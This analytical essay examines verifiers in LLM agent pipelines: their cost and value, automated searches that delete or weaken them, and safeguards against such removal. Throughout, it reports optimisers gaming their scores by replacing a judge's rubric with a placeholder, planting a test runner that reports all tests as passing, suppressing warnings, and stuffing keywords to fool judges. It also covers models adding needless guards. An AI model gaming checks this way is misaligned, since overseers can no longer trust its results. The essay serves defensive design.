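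*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu et al., 2025) measured the overhead of five common verifiers. In the simplest, a model critiques and revises its own answer. The others use a larger model as the critic, take the majority answer from several attempts, ask a judge model to compare independent answers, or have models debate before a judge decides. With a single verifier, an answer cost up to 53.2 times as much and took up to 28.9 times as long.

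Spending more didn't reliably improve the answers. Accuracy sometimes fell, and Ro and colleagues suggest that redundant checks had introduced inconsistencies or conflicting judgments. On coding, mathematics and instruction-following tasks, the answer after verification usually matched the original more than 60% of the time.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of verifier on 500 real software issues. Before each step, the coding agent proposes several actions, and the verifier picks one. An agent based on the model MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of the issues without a verifier and 76.0% with a verifier choosing among five candidates at every step, at 2.32 times the cost. The gain is only two or three issues, and the verifier may have contributed nothing, because the 76.0% comes from a single run while the 75.5% is an average of three runs with a standard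 deviation of 1.4 points. In a repeated comparison with three candidates per step, the agent did very slightly worse with the verifier than without it, at 3.35 times the cost.

Checking fewer steps worked better. When the verifier ran only in the closing phase of the work, about 4% of steps, the agent solved 76.6% of issues at 1.29 times the cost. A small model trained to decide when to check raised the result to 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost. Zou and colleagues tuned that model's threshold on 202 of the same 500 issues, which may have inflated the result. But when they used one untuned threshold with a second coding model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its success rate rose by a similar amount, from 72.6% to 74.3%.

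A verifier can also interfere with the work. When Zou and colleagues told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked for varied ones, its success rate fell to about 70%. They think having to generate alternatives disrupted how the agent explored and repaired the code.

These results support removing a verifier that checks every step, but they don't show that coding agents can do without checks, because the agent could run tests on its own code even in the "no verification" condition.

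Reviewers of finished answers can be useless too. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared reviewers of different strengths in a pipeline where one model answers, another reviews and the first revises. The weakest reviewer changed none of 100 final answers and doubled token use. When a model reviewed its own answers, it detected more errors than any other reviewer but rejected 35% of its correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly.

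Detecting an error is useful only if the pipeline then repairs it or withholds the bad answer. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten command-line agents. They checked their work in 99.5% of cases, and 92.7% of the errors those checks reported were real. But many wrong solutions passed the checks, and the agents failed to repair many of the errors they found. Across the ten agents, repair success correlated almost perfectly with final accuracy (r = 0.98). Better models probably do better at both, so the correlation doesn't prove that improving repair alone would raise accuracy. But it suggests that before removing a disappointing verifier, a designer should look at what the pipeline does after a rejection.

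### What a pipeline can lose

The largest reported loss comes from MAS-Zero, a system that designs a new team of agents for each problem. The system first tries four standard strategies, such as step-by-step reasoning and debate, and then designs and revises a team over five rounds (Ke, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *MAS-ZERO*). This produces nine candidate answers. In the final step, MAS-Verify, a language model ranks the answers by how often they occur, discards invalid ones and selects one of the rest.

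Ke and colleagues removed each of the three main steps in turn, using GPT-4o, and tested each version on AIME24 (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33.3% | 50.6% | 42.0% |
| Without the four standard strategies | 12.5% | 48.4% | 30.5% |
| Without the five rounds of design | 20.0% | 48.7% | 34.4% |
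| Without final verification | 6.7% | 33.8% | 20.3% |

Dropping verification lowered scores by 21.7 points on average, nearly twice as much as dropping any other step. But the version without verification returned the answer from the last round, so it also could not use the other eight. It averaged 20.3%, below the 27.1% that GPT-4o scored by reasoning step by step on its own. A fairer comparison would replace MAS-Verify with a simple rule, such as taking the most common of the nine answers, and measure how much the language model's judgement adds.

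The AIME24 figures may come from different sets of problems. The full system's 33.3% equals 8 of the 24 problems that Ke and colleagues kept for testing, but 6.7% doesn't match any whole number of problems out of 24. It matches 2 of the 30 problems in the complete set. The conclusion still holds, because the full system would score 26.7% on the complete set even if it failed all six additional problems.

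Verification was less helpful on Frames, a set of questions that require web searches. MAS-Zero scored 65.2%, while debate alone, one of its starting strategies, scored 70.5%. Ke and colleagues suspect that the verifier chose wrongly because errors backed by retrieved text are harder to spot. Even here, improving the verifier might be more useful than removing it. When they supplied a verifier with access to the correct answers, accuracy on GPQA approached 95%. That figure overstates what a real verifier could achieve, since nine attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right option by luck.

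*Sherlock* also contains evidence against removal. Ro and colleagues attached verifiers only to selected steps, which raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared with the same workflows without verification. The main model had 8 billion parameters and one of the verifiers used a model with 70 billion, so some of the gain may have come from the larger model. To decide which steps to check, they inserted faults into workflows and measured the damage to the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Removing a reviewer of the final product is therefore risky.

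Cemri and colleagues generally found fewer failures in systems with explicit verifiers, but they warn that a verifier doesn't solve every problem. They recommend checking at several levels, from whether the code runs to whether it meets the user's objective, and collecting test results throughout the work. Removing a reviewer that only confirms that code compiles may make almost no difference to the results. However, ChatDev solved more tasks once it also checked programs against the overall objective, so a trial that removes the shallow reviewer doesn't measure how much a good one would add.

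### Guards against failures that never happened

A score that counts failures can also leave a pipeline with too many checks. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model asked to improve an agent would add protection against a failure that had never occurred.

Their agent plays a simple board game, and the record labels each move legal or illegal. The model reads twelve games and chooses from four optional additions. One repairs badly written moves, one annotates the board without affecting play, one blocks moves off the board, and one blocks a "special-rule violation", which here means illegal castling. The game's move generator cannot produce an illegal castling move, but the researchers can insert one by hand, so they always know whether this fourth addition is needed.

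Five language models each made twelve attempts with three kinds of game record.

| Contents of the games | Runs that added the castling guard |
|---|---|
| Some illegal castling moves, inserted by hand | 60 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with a square repeated in some games | 15 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with no such pattern | 0 of 60 |

In the 15 mistaken runs, the models treated the repeated squares as violations of a rule that the game doesn't have. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15, and two models never made the mistake. The experiment therefore shows that the error can happen, but the 25% rate is weak evidence of how often any other model would make it.

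Wang, Chen and colleagues found three changes that each eliminated the error in these single attempts:

- They replaced the repeated square with patterns that don't resemble a rule in familiar board games, such as moves along one diagonal.
- They added a sentence confirming that the legal and illegal labels covered every rule.
- They stopped telling the model that it was looking at "failing games".

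The next experiment was a loop of four rounds in which the model could add guards but not remove them. The score, which was the share of games with no recorded failure, was already perfect. When the loop accepted any addition that didn't lower the score, 11 of 60 runs ended with the castling guard, even though the instructions no longer implied that there were failures. When it accepted only additions that raised the score, a useless guard could still enter alongside a useful one, as happened in 2 of 60 runs on games with real failures. When the model had to cite a recorded failure that each guard would prevent, and the program checked the citation, no run added the castling guard. All 60 runs on the games with real failures still added both guards they needed.

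Runs acquired the guard at a rate of about 5% per round. If that rate held, 64% of runs would have the guard after 20 rounds, but that is probably too high, because only one new run acquired it in the last round and ten of the eleven cases came from two models.

Wang, Chen and colleagues don't consider this reward hacking, because the useless guard neither raised the score nor harmed play. But in the Berkeley case, the deletion coincided with a higher score and worse programs. Both errors are possible because a search treats an edit according to how it changes the failure count, which records only what happened with the current design. The count leaves out errors that a verifier kept from reaching the user, and it doesn't show whether a guard has anything to prevent.

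| Edit | Recorded failures | If the search accepts ties | If it accepts only improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a guard against a failure that never occurs | No change | Accepted | Rejected, unless combined with a useful edit |
| Delete that guard | No change | Accepted | Rejected |
| Delete a useful verifier that often gets marked down | Fewer | Accepted | Accepted |

A search that accepts only improvements could therefore keep a useless guard and delete a useful verifier. A small score penalty for each component would help the search remove the guard, but it would also strengthen the incentive to delete the verifier.

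In a separate experiment, Wang, Chen and colleagues also observed wrongful deletions. They gave language models an overbuilt system and a ledger of how much each component had contributed. When the ledger was accurate, the models removed useless components 94% of the time and kept the useful ones. When it falsely listed a useful repair component as contributing nothing, the models deleted that component 96% of the time. The Berkeley score partly resembles the false ledger, since it counts a verifier's mistakes but omits the errors it catches. However, the models in this experiment read the ledger before choosing what to delete, whereas it is unclear from the published Berkeley accounts why the language model proposed the deletion.

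### Telling a simplification from a shortcut

A designer can test whether a verifier is worth keeping by running the pipeline with and without it on held-out tasks and comparing success and cost. Everything else should stay the same, including the number of coders. The comparison should leave out the penalty for verification failures, because a pipeline with no verifier has little or no checking for an annotator to mark down. Setting c and m to zero in the removal condition derived earlier reduces it to k > wD, so removal is better only if running the verifier costs more than the success it adds is worth.

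Other errors can still be useful evidence if both designs can make them. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) reports such a test with an agent in a simulated science laboratory. With checks that blocked invalid or repeatedly ineffective actions, none of 241 tasks contained the targeted errors. Without the checks, 30 did. The version without checks ran only once, but a rise from 0 to 30 is unlikely to be due to chance. This count measures mistakes in the work itself, so it goes up when a useful check is removed.

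This comparison needs tasks that did not guide the search. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), removing an exit gate from an agent with a 4-billion-parameter model did not change its score on the development tasks. On held-out tasks, its score fell by 0.077, and the share of tasks on which it delivered a result fell from 88% to 73%. Removing the gate had no clear effect with a 9-billion-parameter model, so a verifier that is unnecessary for one model may still be necessary for another.

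If the verifier acts only at the end, a designer can grade each piece of work before and after the review. This avoids the random variation between separate runs and shows both what the verifier repaired and what it damaged. If it repairs and damages equal numbers of answers, it does not improve accuracy, however many it changes. *Evidence-Based Actor-Verifier Reasoning for Echocardiographic Agents* (2026) reports that, in a system that answers questions about heart scans, the verifier corrected 20 wrong answers and made 6 correct answers wrong, and accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.76.

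A hypothetical pipeline writes small games. Without a reviewer, 480 of 1,000 held-out games work. The developer tests two reviewers separately. Reviewer A checks that the code compiles and has no leftover "TODO" comments. Reviewer B plays each game and compares the result with the rules. Each broken game costs $5 of a person's time to fix.

| Result for 1,000 games | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
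| Broken games repaired | 5 | 150 |
| Working games damaged | 4 | 30 |
| Working games after review | 481 | 600 |
| Net gain, with approximate 95% interval | 1 (−5 to 7) | 120 (95 to 145) |
| Value of the net gain | $5 | $600 |
| Cost of the reviewer | $80 | $150 |

Removing reviewer A is justified because the reviewer costs $80 and would save only seven games, worth $35, even at the top of the interval. Reviewer B costs $150 but saves 95 games, worth $475, even at the bottom of the interval, so removing it is not justified.

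Deleting either reviewer could raise the Berkeley score. Suppose the annotator records an average of two failures per run with either reviewer in place, including 0.8 verification failures that are no longer recorded once the reviewer is deleted. The score then rises from 0.33 to 0.45 in both cases.

The decision about reviewer A also depends on how much a failure costs. If each broken program cost $1,000, the interval would run from a loss of about $5,000 to a gain of about $7,000, and the developer would need a larger test before deleting the reviewer. The same caution applies to the reviewer in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. It changed none of 100 answers, but with a sample that small, it could still change up to about 3% of answers in general use. The held-out tasks also have to include the errors the verifier is meant to catch. The tests for libtiff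 did not, so deleting its overflow check looked like a repair.

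## Safeguards against removal and how each can fail

If a held-out comparison shows that a verifier is worth keeping, the designer has to stop the search from deleting it, and from weakening it so that it stays in the pipeline but checks less. A rule that the pipeline must include a verifier prevents deletion but not weakening, because a verifier that never finds anything still satisfies the rule.

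### The locked verifier in the mathematics experiment

In early runs on olympiad mathematics, Kadakia and colleagues at Berkeley did not make verification a hard constraint, and the search removed or bypassed it. They write that the change immediately reduced verification failures and made the answers worse, though they give no figures. They then locked the verifier so that the search could not remove it.

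OpenEvolve could edit only a bounded block of the pipeline's code, which included the prompts and message routing. The post doesn't show the code for the lock on the verifier. A simple lock would keep both the verifier's code and the call that runs it outside the editable block. Protecting only the verifier's code would not be enough, because a search that can edit the routing could make answers bypass the verifier.

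Kadakia and colleagues started with a pipeline of three agents: a translator that restated each problem in purely mathematical terms, a reasoner that solved it, and a verifier. They ran OpenEvolve for 50 iterations on 20 OlympiadBench problems, once with accuracy as the score and once with the MAST failure count, which came from an annotator that knew whether each answer was correct. The MAST-guided search produced a pipeline of seven agents: a translator, planner, reformulator, reasoner, independent checker, sanity checker and finaliser. On 100 held-out problems, this pipeline scored 33%, against 25% for the one from the accuracy-only search, and was barely slower, averaging 8.08 seconds against 7.90.

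The evidence for this gain is weak. The post's Q&A gives it as six percentage points, apparently for the same comparison. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 6.4 points, so even a gain of eight points is only 1.25 standard errors.

Results for each problem would help show whether the difference is due to chance, since both pipelines presumably faced the same 100 problems. If the MAST-guided pipeline solved every problem the other did plus eight more, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.008). If it solved 14 problems that the other missed but failed on six that the other solved, chance would still be plausible (p = 0.12). Each figure also seems to come from a single search, and OpenEvolve's results vary a lot between runs.

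Even a firmer result would not show what the lock contributed, because the experiment compares two scores and the lock seems to have applied to both searches. Kadakia and colleagues call the lock's effect "crucial" and credit the lock with the discovery of the finaliser, which reduces the answer to a single line, but they report no control run without the lock. A proper test would compare locked and editable verifiers using the same score, problems and number of iterations, and would repeat both conditions several times.

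The lock may also have protected a fairly shallow check. According to the post, the original verifier enforced "strict output compliance", and the finaliser improved its pass rate by removing extra text. A verifier like this could accept a wrong number in the right format.

The search itself added a more substantial check, an independent checker that recomputes each answer from the reformulator's one-line statement of the problem and ignores all earlier arithmetic. But if the reformulator misstates the problem, the reasoner and the checker will both solve the wrong one. The checker's prompt also limits its output to its own answer, with no comparison to the reasoner's. Unless the sanity checker compares the two, the pipeline may just replace the reasoner's answer with the checker's.

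### A verifier that checks very little

SimpleVerifier, the agent that the restricted search added to the programming team, shows how little a verifier can check. Its code describes its job as "strong verification". As printed in the post by Cemri and colleagues, it passes a program under three conditions:

1. The program is valid Python.
2. The tests are valid Python and contain either an assertion or a function whose name starts with "test_".
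3. The name of at least one function in the program appears somewhere in the text of the tests.

SimpleVerifier never runs the tests. Suppose a coder writes a function named "add" that subtracts its second number from its first, and a tester writes a function named "test_add" that only asserts True. SimpleVerifier would pass this program because both files are valid Python, the tests contain an assertion, and the word "add" appears in "test_add".

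Running that test would not reveal the error either, because an assertion of True can't fail. To catch the error, the tester would have to assert a real expectation, such as that adding 2 and 3 gives 5, and something would have to run the test.

The third condition is also very loose, since one matching name is enough for the whole program. A chess program with 50 functions would meet it even if the tests mentioned only one of them. But a correct program with no functions would fail, because it has no name to match.

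Cemri and colleagues say that SimpleVerifier catches verification failures early, before the expensive review by a language model. In the printed chain, however, it comes after the reviewer. It may instead have improved the score by adding a "PASS" or "FAIL" line to the transcript. An annotator that sees an explicit verdict may be less likely to record missing verification, even if the verdict means little. The post includes no test of this.

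A designer can detect a weak verifier by testing it on cases with known answers. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, tests its own verifier this way. It starts from a correct sequence of actions, makes some changes that keep the sequence correct and others that make it wrong, and checks the verifier's verdict on each version.

A pipeline search could similarly test each design's verifier on a fixed set of working and broken programs, including the "add" function that subtracts. A verifier that passes everything would misjudge every broken program, and one that rejects everything would misjudge every working program. The designer would have to hide these programs from the search, or the search could produce a verifier that recognises them. Even then, the test would cover only the kinds of error the designer thought to include.

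### A guard that misses a deletion

Cemri and colleagues also published a short template for readers who want to run their own search. Before scoring a design, the template calls a guard function that checks the "enabled" setting in an entry named "verification". The guard rejects the design if the setting is false, but treats verification as enabled if the setting or the whole entry is missing.

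| Design | Guard's decision |
|---|---|
| Verification marked as enabled | Accept |
| Verification marked as disabled | Reject |
| Entry present, but the "enabled" setting deleted | Accept |
| Whole verification entry deleted | Accept |
| Verification marked as enabled, but no agent checks anything | Accept |

The guard therefore rejects a design that disables verification but accepts one that deletes the entry. A comment in the code lists removed or merged verification, missing evidence for stopping, and unlimited turns as possible violations, but the code tests only the one setting.

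This is a tutorial template, and nothing in the post indicates that the group used it in its own runs. The starting configuration printed for those runs lists the agents, the communication protocol and the workflow, but has no entry for verification. If someone translated the two-coder team into the template's format in the same way, the guard would accept it.

The first repair is to treat a missing entry or setting as disabled, so that the guard accepts only an explicit "true". Deleting an entry would then no longer bypass the guard, but the guard would still rely on the design's own declarations. It should also inspect the assembled pipeline to confirm that the required verifier is present and that every route to the user passes through it.

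After each run, code outside the edit scope should confirm that the verifier gave a verdict on the exact version of the program that the pipeline delivered. Otherwise, a coder could change the program after it passed.

### Counting a missing check as a failure

A check may fail to run even when the verifier is in place. Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, Multi-step SWE, gives a step zero if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, or if grading exceeds its time limit. If a group declares 200 cases and only 199 run, the step gets zero even if all 199 pass. Counting only failed tests would give the same result a perfect score.

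The equivalent rule for a pipeline search would give a run zero if the verifier returned no verdict on the finished work. This is stricter than a fixed penalty for a missing check, because gains elsewhere can't make up for a zero.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes what can happen when missing results receive a harmless default. In an early prototype, one language model rated the quality of code from 1 to 5, and another rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the scoring code silently recorded a 3 for each missing rating. These happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search kept the empty rubric. If the code had recorded the largest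 possible error for each missing rating, the rewrite would have scored much worse than the original.

A strict rule can also reject good designs. In another of Wahi's cases, an edit changed the output from a single record to a list. The answers were correct, but the scoring script couldn't read a list. Depending on the set-up, this mismatch either stopped the run or scored every answer zero, and the search discarded the edit. A designer who counts missing results as failures therefore needs a way to recognise faults in the evaluator, such as regularly running a design known to work.

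A complete set of test results may also be false. In one attack on their own verifiers, Zeng and colleagues planted a replacement for a standard testing component, and the replacement reported every test as passing. They blocked this attack by making the verifier load its own test runner first.

Another attack turned off the warnings that a program was using outdated features, so the check for outdated features found no warnings and passed. As in the two-coder team, the problem was hidden once the part that reported it stopped working. The verifier now captures the warnings inside the running program, where the configuration can't turn them off.

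The search also must not be able to change the required number of tests. If it can edit both the tests and that number, it can delete a difficult case and lower the number by one.

A search won't necessarily find such a shortcut. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) studied an agent that designs machine-learning pipelines and makes claims about them, such as which features of the data matter. A verifier tests a claim about a feature by removing it and retraining the model. The agent could have reduced the number of claims that might fail by making fewer of them. It shortened its lists when instructed to, but the search never led it to do so. The paper attributes this largely to short runs and to feedback that didn't include the number of claims, so a longer or better-informed search might have a different result.

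### Putting task success first

Another safeguard is to score the finished work first and consider penalties only if the work succeeds. Zeng and colleagues use a rule like this for tasks where an agent must speed up existing software. The reward is c × v, where c is 1 if the output is correct and v is 1 if the program is fast enough, so a fast program with the wrong output earns zero.

The simplest version for the Berkeley search would count 1/(1 + n) only when the program works, but this would probably not have prevented the removal. The table below assumes that recorded failures are equally common in successful and unsuccessful runs. It also assumes that the published success rates and penalty scores belong to the same teams, which is likely for the two-coder team but less certain for the best restricted design.

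| Team | Success rate | Penalty score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting team | 40% | 0.136 | 0.05 |
| Two coders | 30% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Best restricted design | 53% | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The two-coder team would still score nearly three times as high as the starting team. The combined score gives no credit for failed runs, but a large drop in recorded failures can outweigh a modest drop in success. The restricted design would outscore the two-coder team, but only if the search found it.

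A safer rule compares success rates first and uses the failure count only to break ties. With accurate measurements, the two-coder team would then lose to the starting team. But with only six tasks, a team with a true success rate of 30% would equal or beat a team with a true rate of 40% in about 47% of comparisons. With 100 tasks, that falls to about 8%.

If the tasks are so hard that every design fails all of them, the designs tie and the failure count determines which one survives, so deleting the verifier again gives a design an advantage. The designer therefore needs some tasks that the current pipeline can solve, even if the aim is to improve it on harder ones.

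This safeguard can prevent both the removal and the weakening of checks, because it measures the result regardless of how the checks were lost. But the search needs correct information about success. Wahi describes a data-processing error that reversed some of the labels used to test a contract-review agent, so that a contract missing required tax clauses counted as compliant. When the agent correctly flagged the omission, this was scored as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt, a change that the faulty scoring rewarded.

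### Keeping the evaluator outside the edit scope

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a coding agent improves another agent's code. File permissions keep the coding agent from editing the tests, the reference solutions or the evaluation code. It can request an evaluation only through a tool with a fixed budget, and it can't see the held-out test data.

These restrictions address tampering with the evaluator, but they don't stop the coding agent from deleting a verifier inside the agent it is improving, because that code is meant to be editable. To prevent this, the designer would also have to protect the verifier and the code that calls it.

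Even a protected evaluator can depend on code that the search controls. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, but reward hacking was still frequent. One user found that a program had created a new kind of list and changed the meaning of its length. An evaluator that checked the length of such a list would get a false value, even with its own code intact. The study gives no rate for these hacks.

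*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) protects verification in an optimiser that improves another agent and can also rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes. Each new version of the optimiser must keep all the original verification tools, though it can build others on top of them. The methods for evaluating and selecting agents stay fixed.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that an optimiser that rewrites itself needs such tools. When an optimiser could rewrite itself but couldn't test its edits before submitting them, none of its later agents beat the starting agent on the validation tasks. When it could first test a draft on a training task, the selected agent solved 41.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 34.0% for the starting agent. However, an optimiser that could neither test drafts nor rewrite itself produced an agent that solved 39.2%, so most of the gain required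 neither ability. Adding only the testing tool raised this to 39.8%. Each condition used only one search, so the remaining differences may be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't test the rule against deletion, because it includes no optimiser that could delete the tool. The rule also lets the optimiser decide when to use its verification tools, so a tool could remain available but go unused.

Broad restrictions on what the optimiser can edit may block useful changes. In a post about VeRO, Ursekar and colleagues report that more than half of all edits after the first phase changed prompts, but the largest improvements came from structural changes, such as new tools or better control flow. Freezing the whole structure would protect a verifier but prevent those improvements. Locking only the verifier and its place in the route would leave the rest of the structure open to edits.

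Protecting the evaluator doesn't have to prevent progress. Claude Code improved the target agents by 8% on average within VeRO and by 3% without VeRO's tools. VeRO also gave it detailed records of earlier runs, so the restrictions may not have contributed to the larger gain.

### Deterministic checks beside model judges

A verifier or evaluator that relies on a language model's judgement can be misled even if it stays in place. *Gaia2* reports that an agent trained with its verifier learned to add increasingly complex code to its outputs. This overwhelmed the judging model, which then accepted wrong answers. Adding a check on output style stopped the exploit.

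Wahi reports a similar problem with a judge that favoured certain keywords. An optimiser made the agent add those keywords to its explanations. The pass rate for the agent's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at identifying defects did not improve.

Wahi therefore applies fixed rules to each edit before a model reviews it. The rules limit the number of changes and added examples, block instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the edited prompt still has the required format. The model can't approve an edit that a rule has rejected.

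*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed rules for agents that write fast code for graphics processors. An inspector rejects a program before it is compiled if it lacks custom code for the processor, changes the timing functions, starts background processes or breaks other rules. A rejected program can never become the best attempt, however fast it is. The prompt also tells the agent not to cheat, but Tam and colleagues don't treat that instruction as enforcement.

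A similar rule could invalidate any pipeline that lacks the required verifier. But a component that does nothing can satisfy a rule that only checks whether one is present. Tam and colleagues anticipated this problem in their own setting, and their rules also require the custom code to carry out a complete operation. They dropped three test problems as well, whose correct output was zero or nearly zero, because a program that always returned zeros would pass.

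Wahi's production records give some idea of how often such safeguards intervene. Over about 50 iterations on ten sets of tasks, they logged 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The edit lowered the measured pass rate | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
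| The agent passed a deliberately impossible test | 1 |

The six edits that lowered the pass rate had passed both the fixed rules and the model reviewer. One of them cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system detected the drops only by rerunning the tasks.

The total of 13 slightly overstates what the safeguards achieved. The two edits with too many examples seem to have followed the optimiser's instructions, which allowed three examples per turn, while the rule allowed only one. The total also includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi writes elsewhere that the automated gate promoted that edit and only a human audit caught it.

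Wahi also acknowledges that a fixed rule catches only what its author anticipated. It is easy to anticipate and describe deleting a required verifier, but a verifier can become weaker in many ways, and it would be hard to write a rule for each.

### Reviewing each edit

VeRO automatically saves every edit in a version history, so a reviewer can see what changed and restore an earlier version. The record helps only if someone examines it, as people did when they found the deleted markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

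The Berkeley deletion would have been easy to spot in the list of team members, but weakening a verifier may look more harmless. For example, a limit on how much of a program the reviewer sees could pass as a sensible way to save tokens.

People can't read every edit in a large search, because an AlphaEvolve experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs, often with thousands of lines each. Bäuerle and colleagues found that users mostly relied on score charts, visualisations and the mathematical objects the programs produced. The system also had a critique agent that looked for known forms of reward hacking before an experiment started. It was effective against common problems, but new ones still appeared during the search.

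A language model can review far more edits with little extra compute. In one of Wahi's runs, diagnosing the failures, drafting an edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the evaluation took about 45 million. But model reviewers make mistakes. One of Wahi's judges gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that contained passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. A reviewer with the same tendency might approve an edit that hides problems the verifier reports.

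An optimiser can also learn from repeated reviews what a particular reviewer will accept. In Wahi's system, the optimiser gets up to three attempts and keeps the reviewer's earlier objections in its context. A third draft may therefore suit that reviewer better without being better work.

A practical compromise is for a program to flag every edit that affects the verifier's code, prompt, inputs or place in the route, and for a person to review those edits. The Berkeley searches ran for no more than about 100 iterations, so a reviewer would have had a manageable number of edits to read.

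### Removal and weakening compared

The table below applies the safeguards to two designs. One is the two-coder team. The other keeps its reviewer, but the search has changed the reviewer to always report a pass. The entries are deduced from how each safeguard works, not from experiments.

| Safeguard | Two coders, no verifier | Reviewer that always reports a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lock on the verifier's code, prompt and place in the route | Prevents it | Prevents it |
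| Published guard template | Accepts it if the verification entry is missing | Accepts it if the entry says "enabled" or is missing |
| Zero for a missing verdict | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Task success compared before failures | Rejects it if the tasks reveal the loss | Rejects it if the tasks reveal the loss |
| Protected evaluator, editable pipeline | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Fixed rule that requires a verifier | Rejects it | Accepts it |
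| Known broken programs given to the verifier | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Review of each edit | Probably catches it | May miss it |

A full lock prevents both changes, but it also stops the search from improving the verifier. This is a serious drawback if the original verifier is poor, and many of the verifiers that Cemri and colleagues examined were. The designer could instead let the search edit the verifier, require a verdict on every finished program, and test each new version on known working and broken programs. These tests take little compute because they run only the verifier. Designs that pass could then go on to the comparison of task success, which takes more compute.
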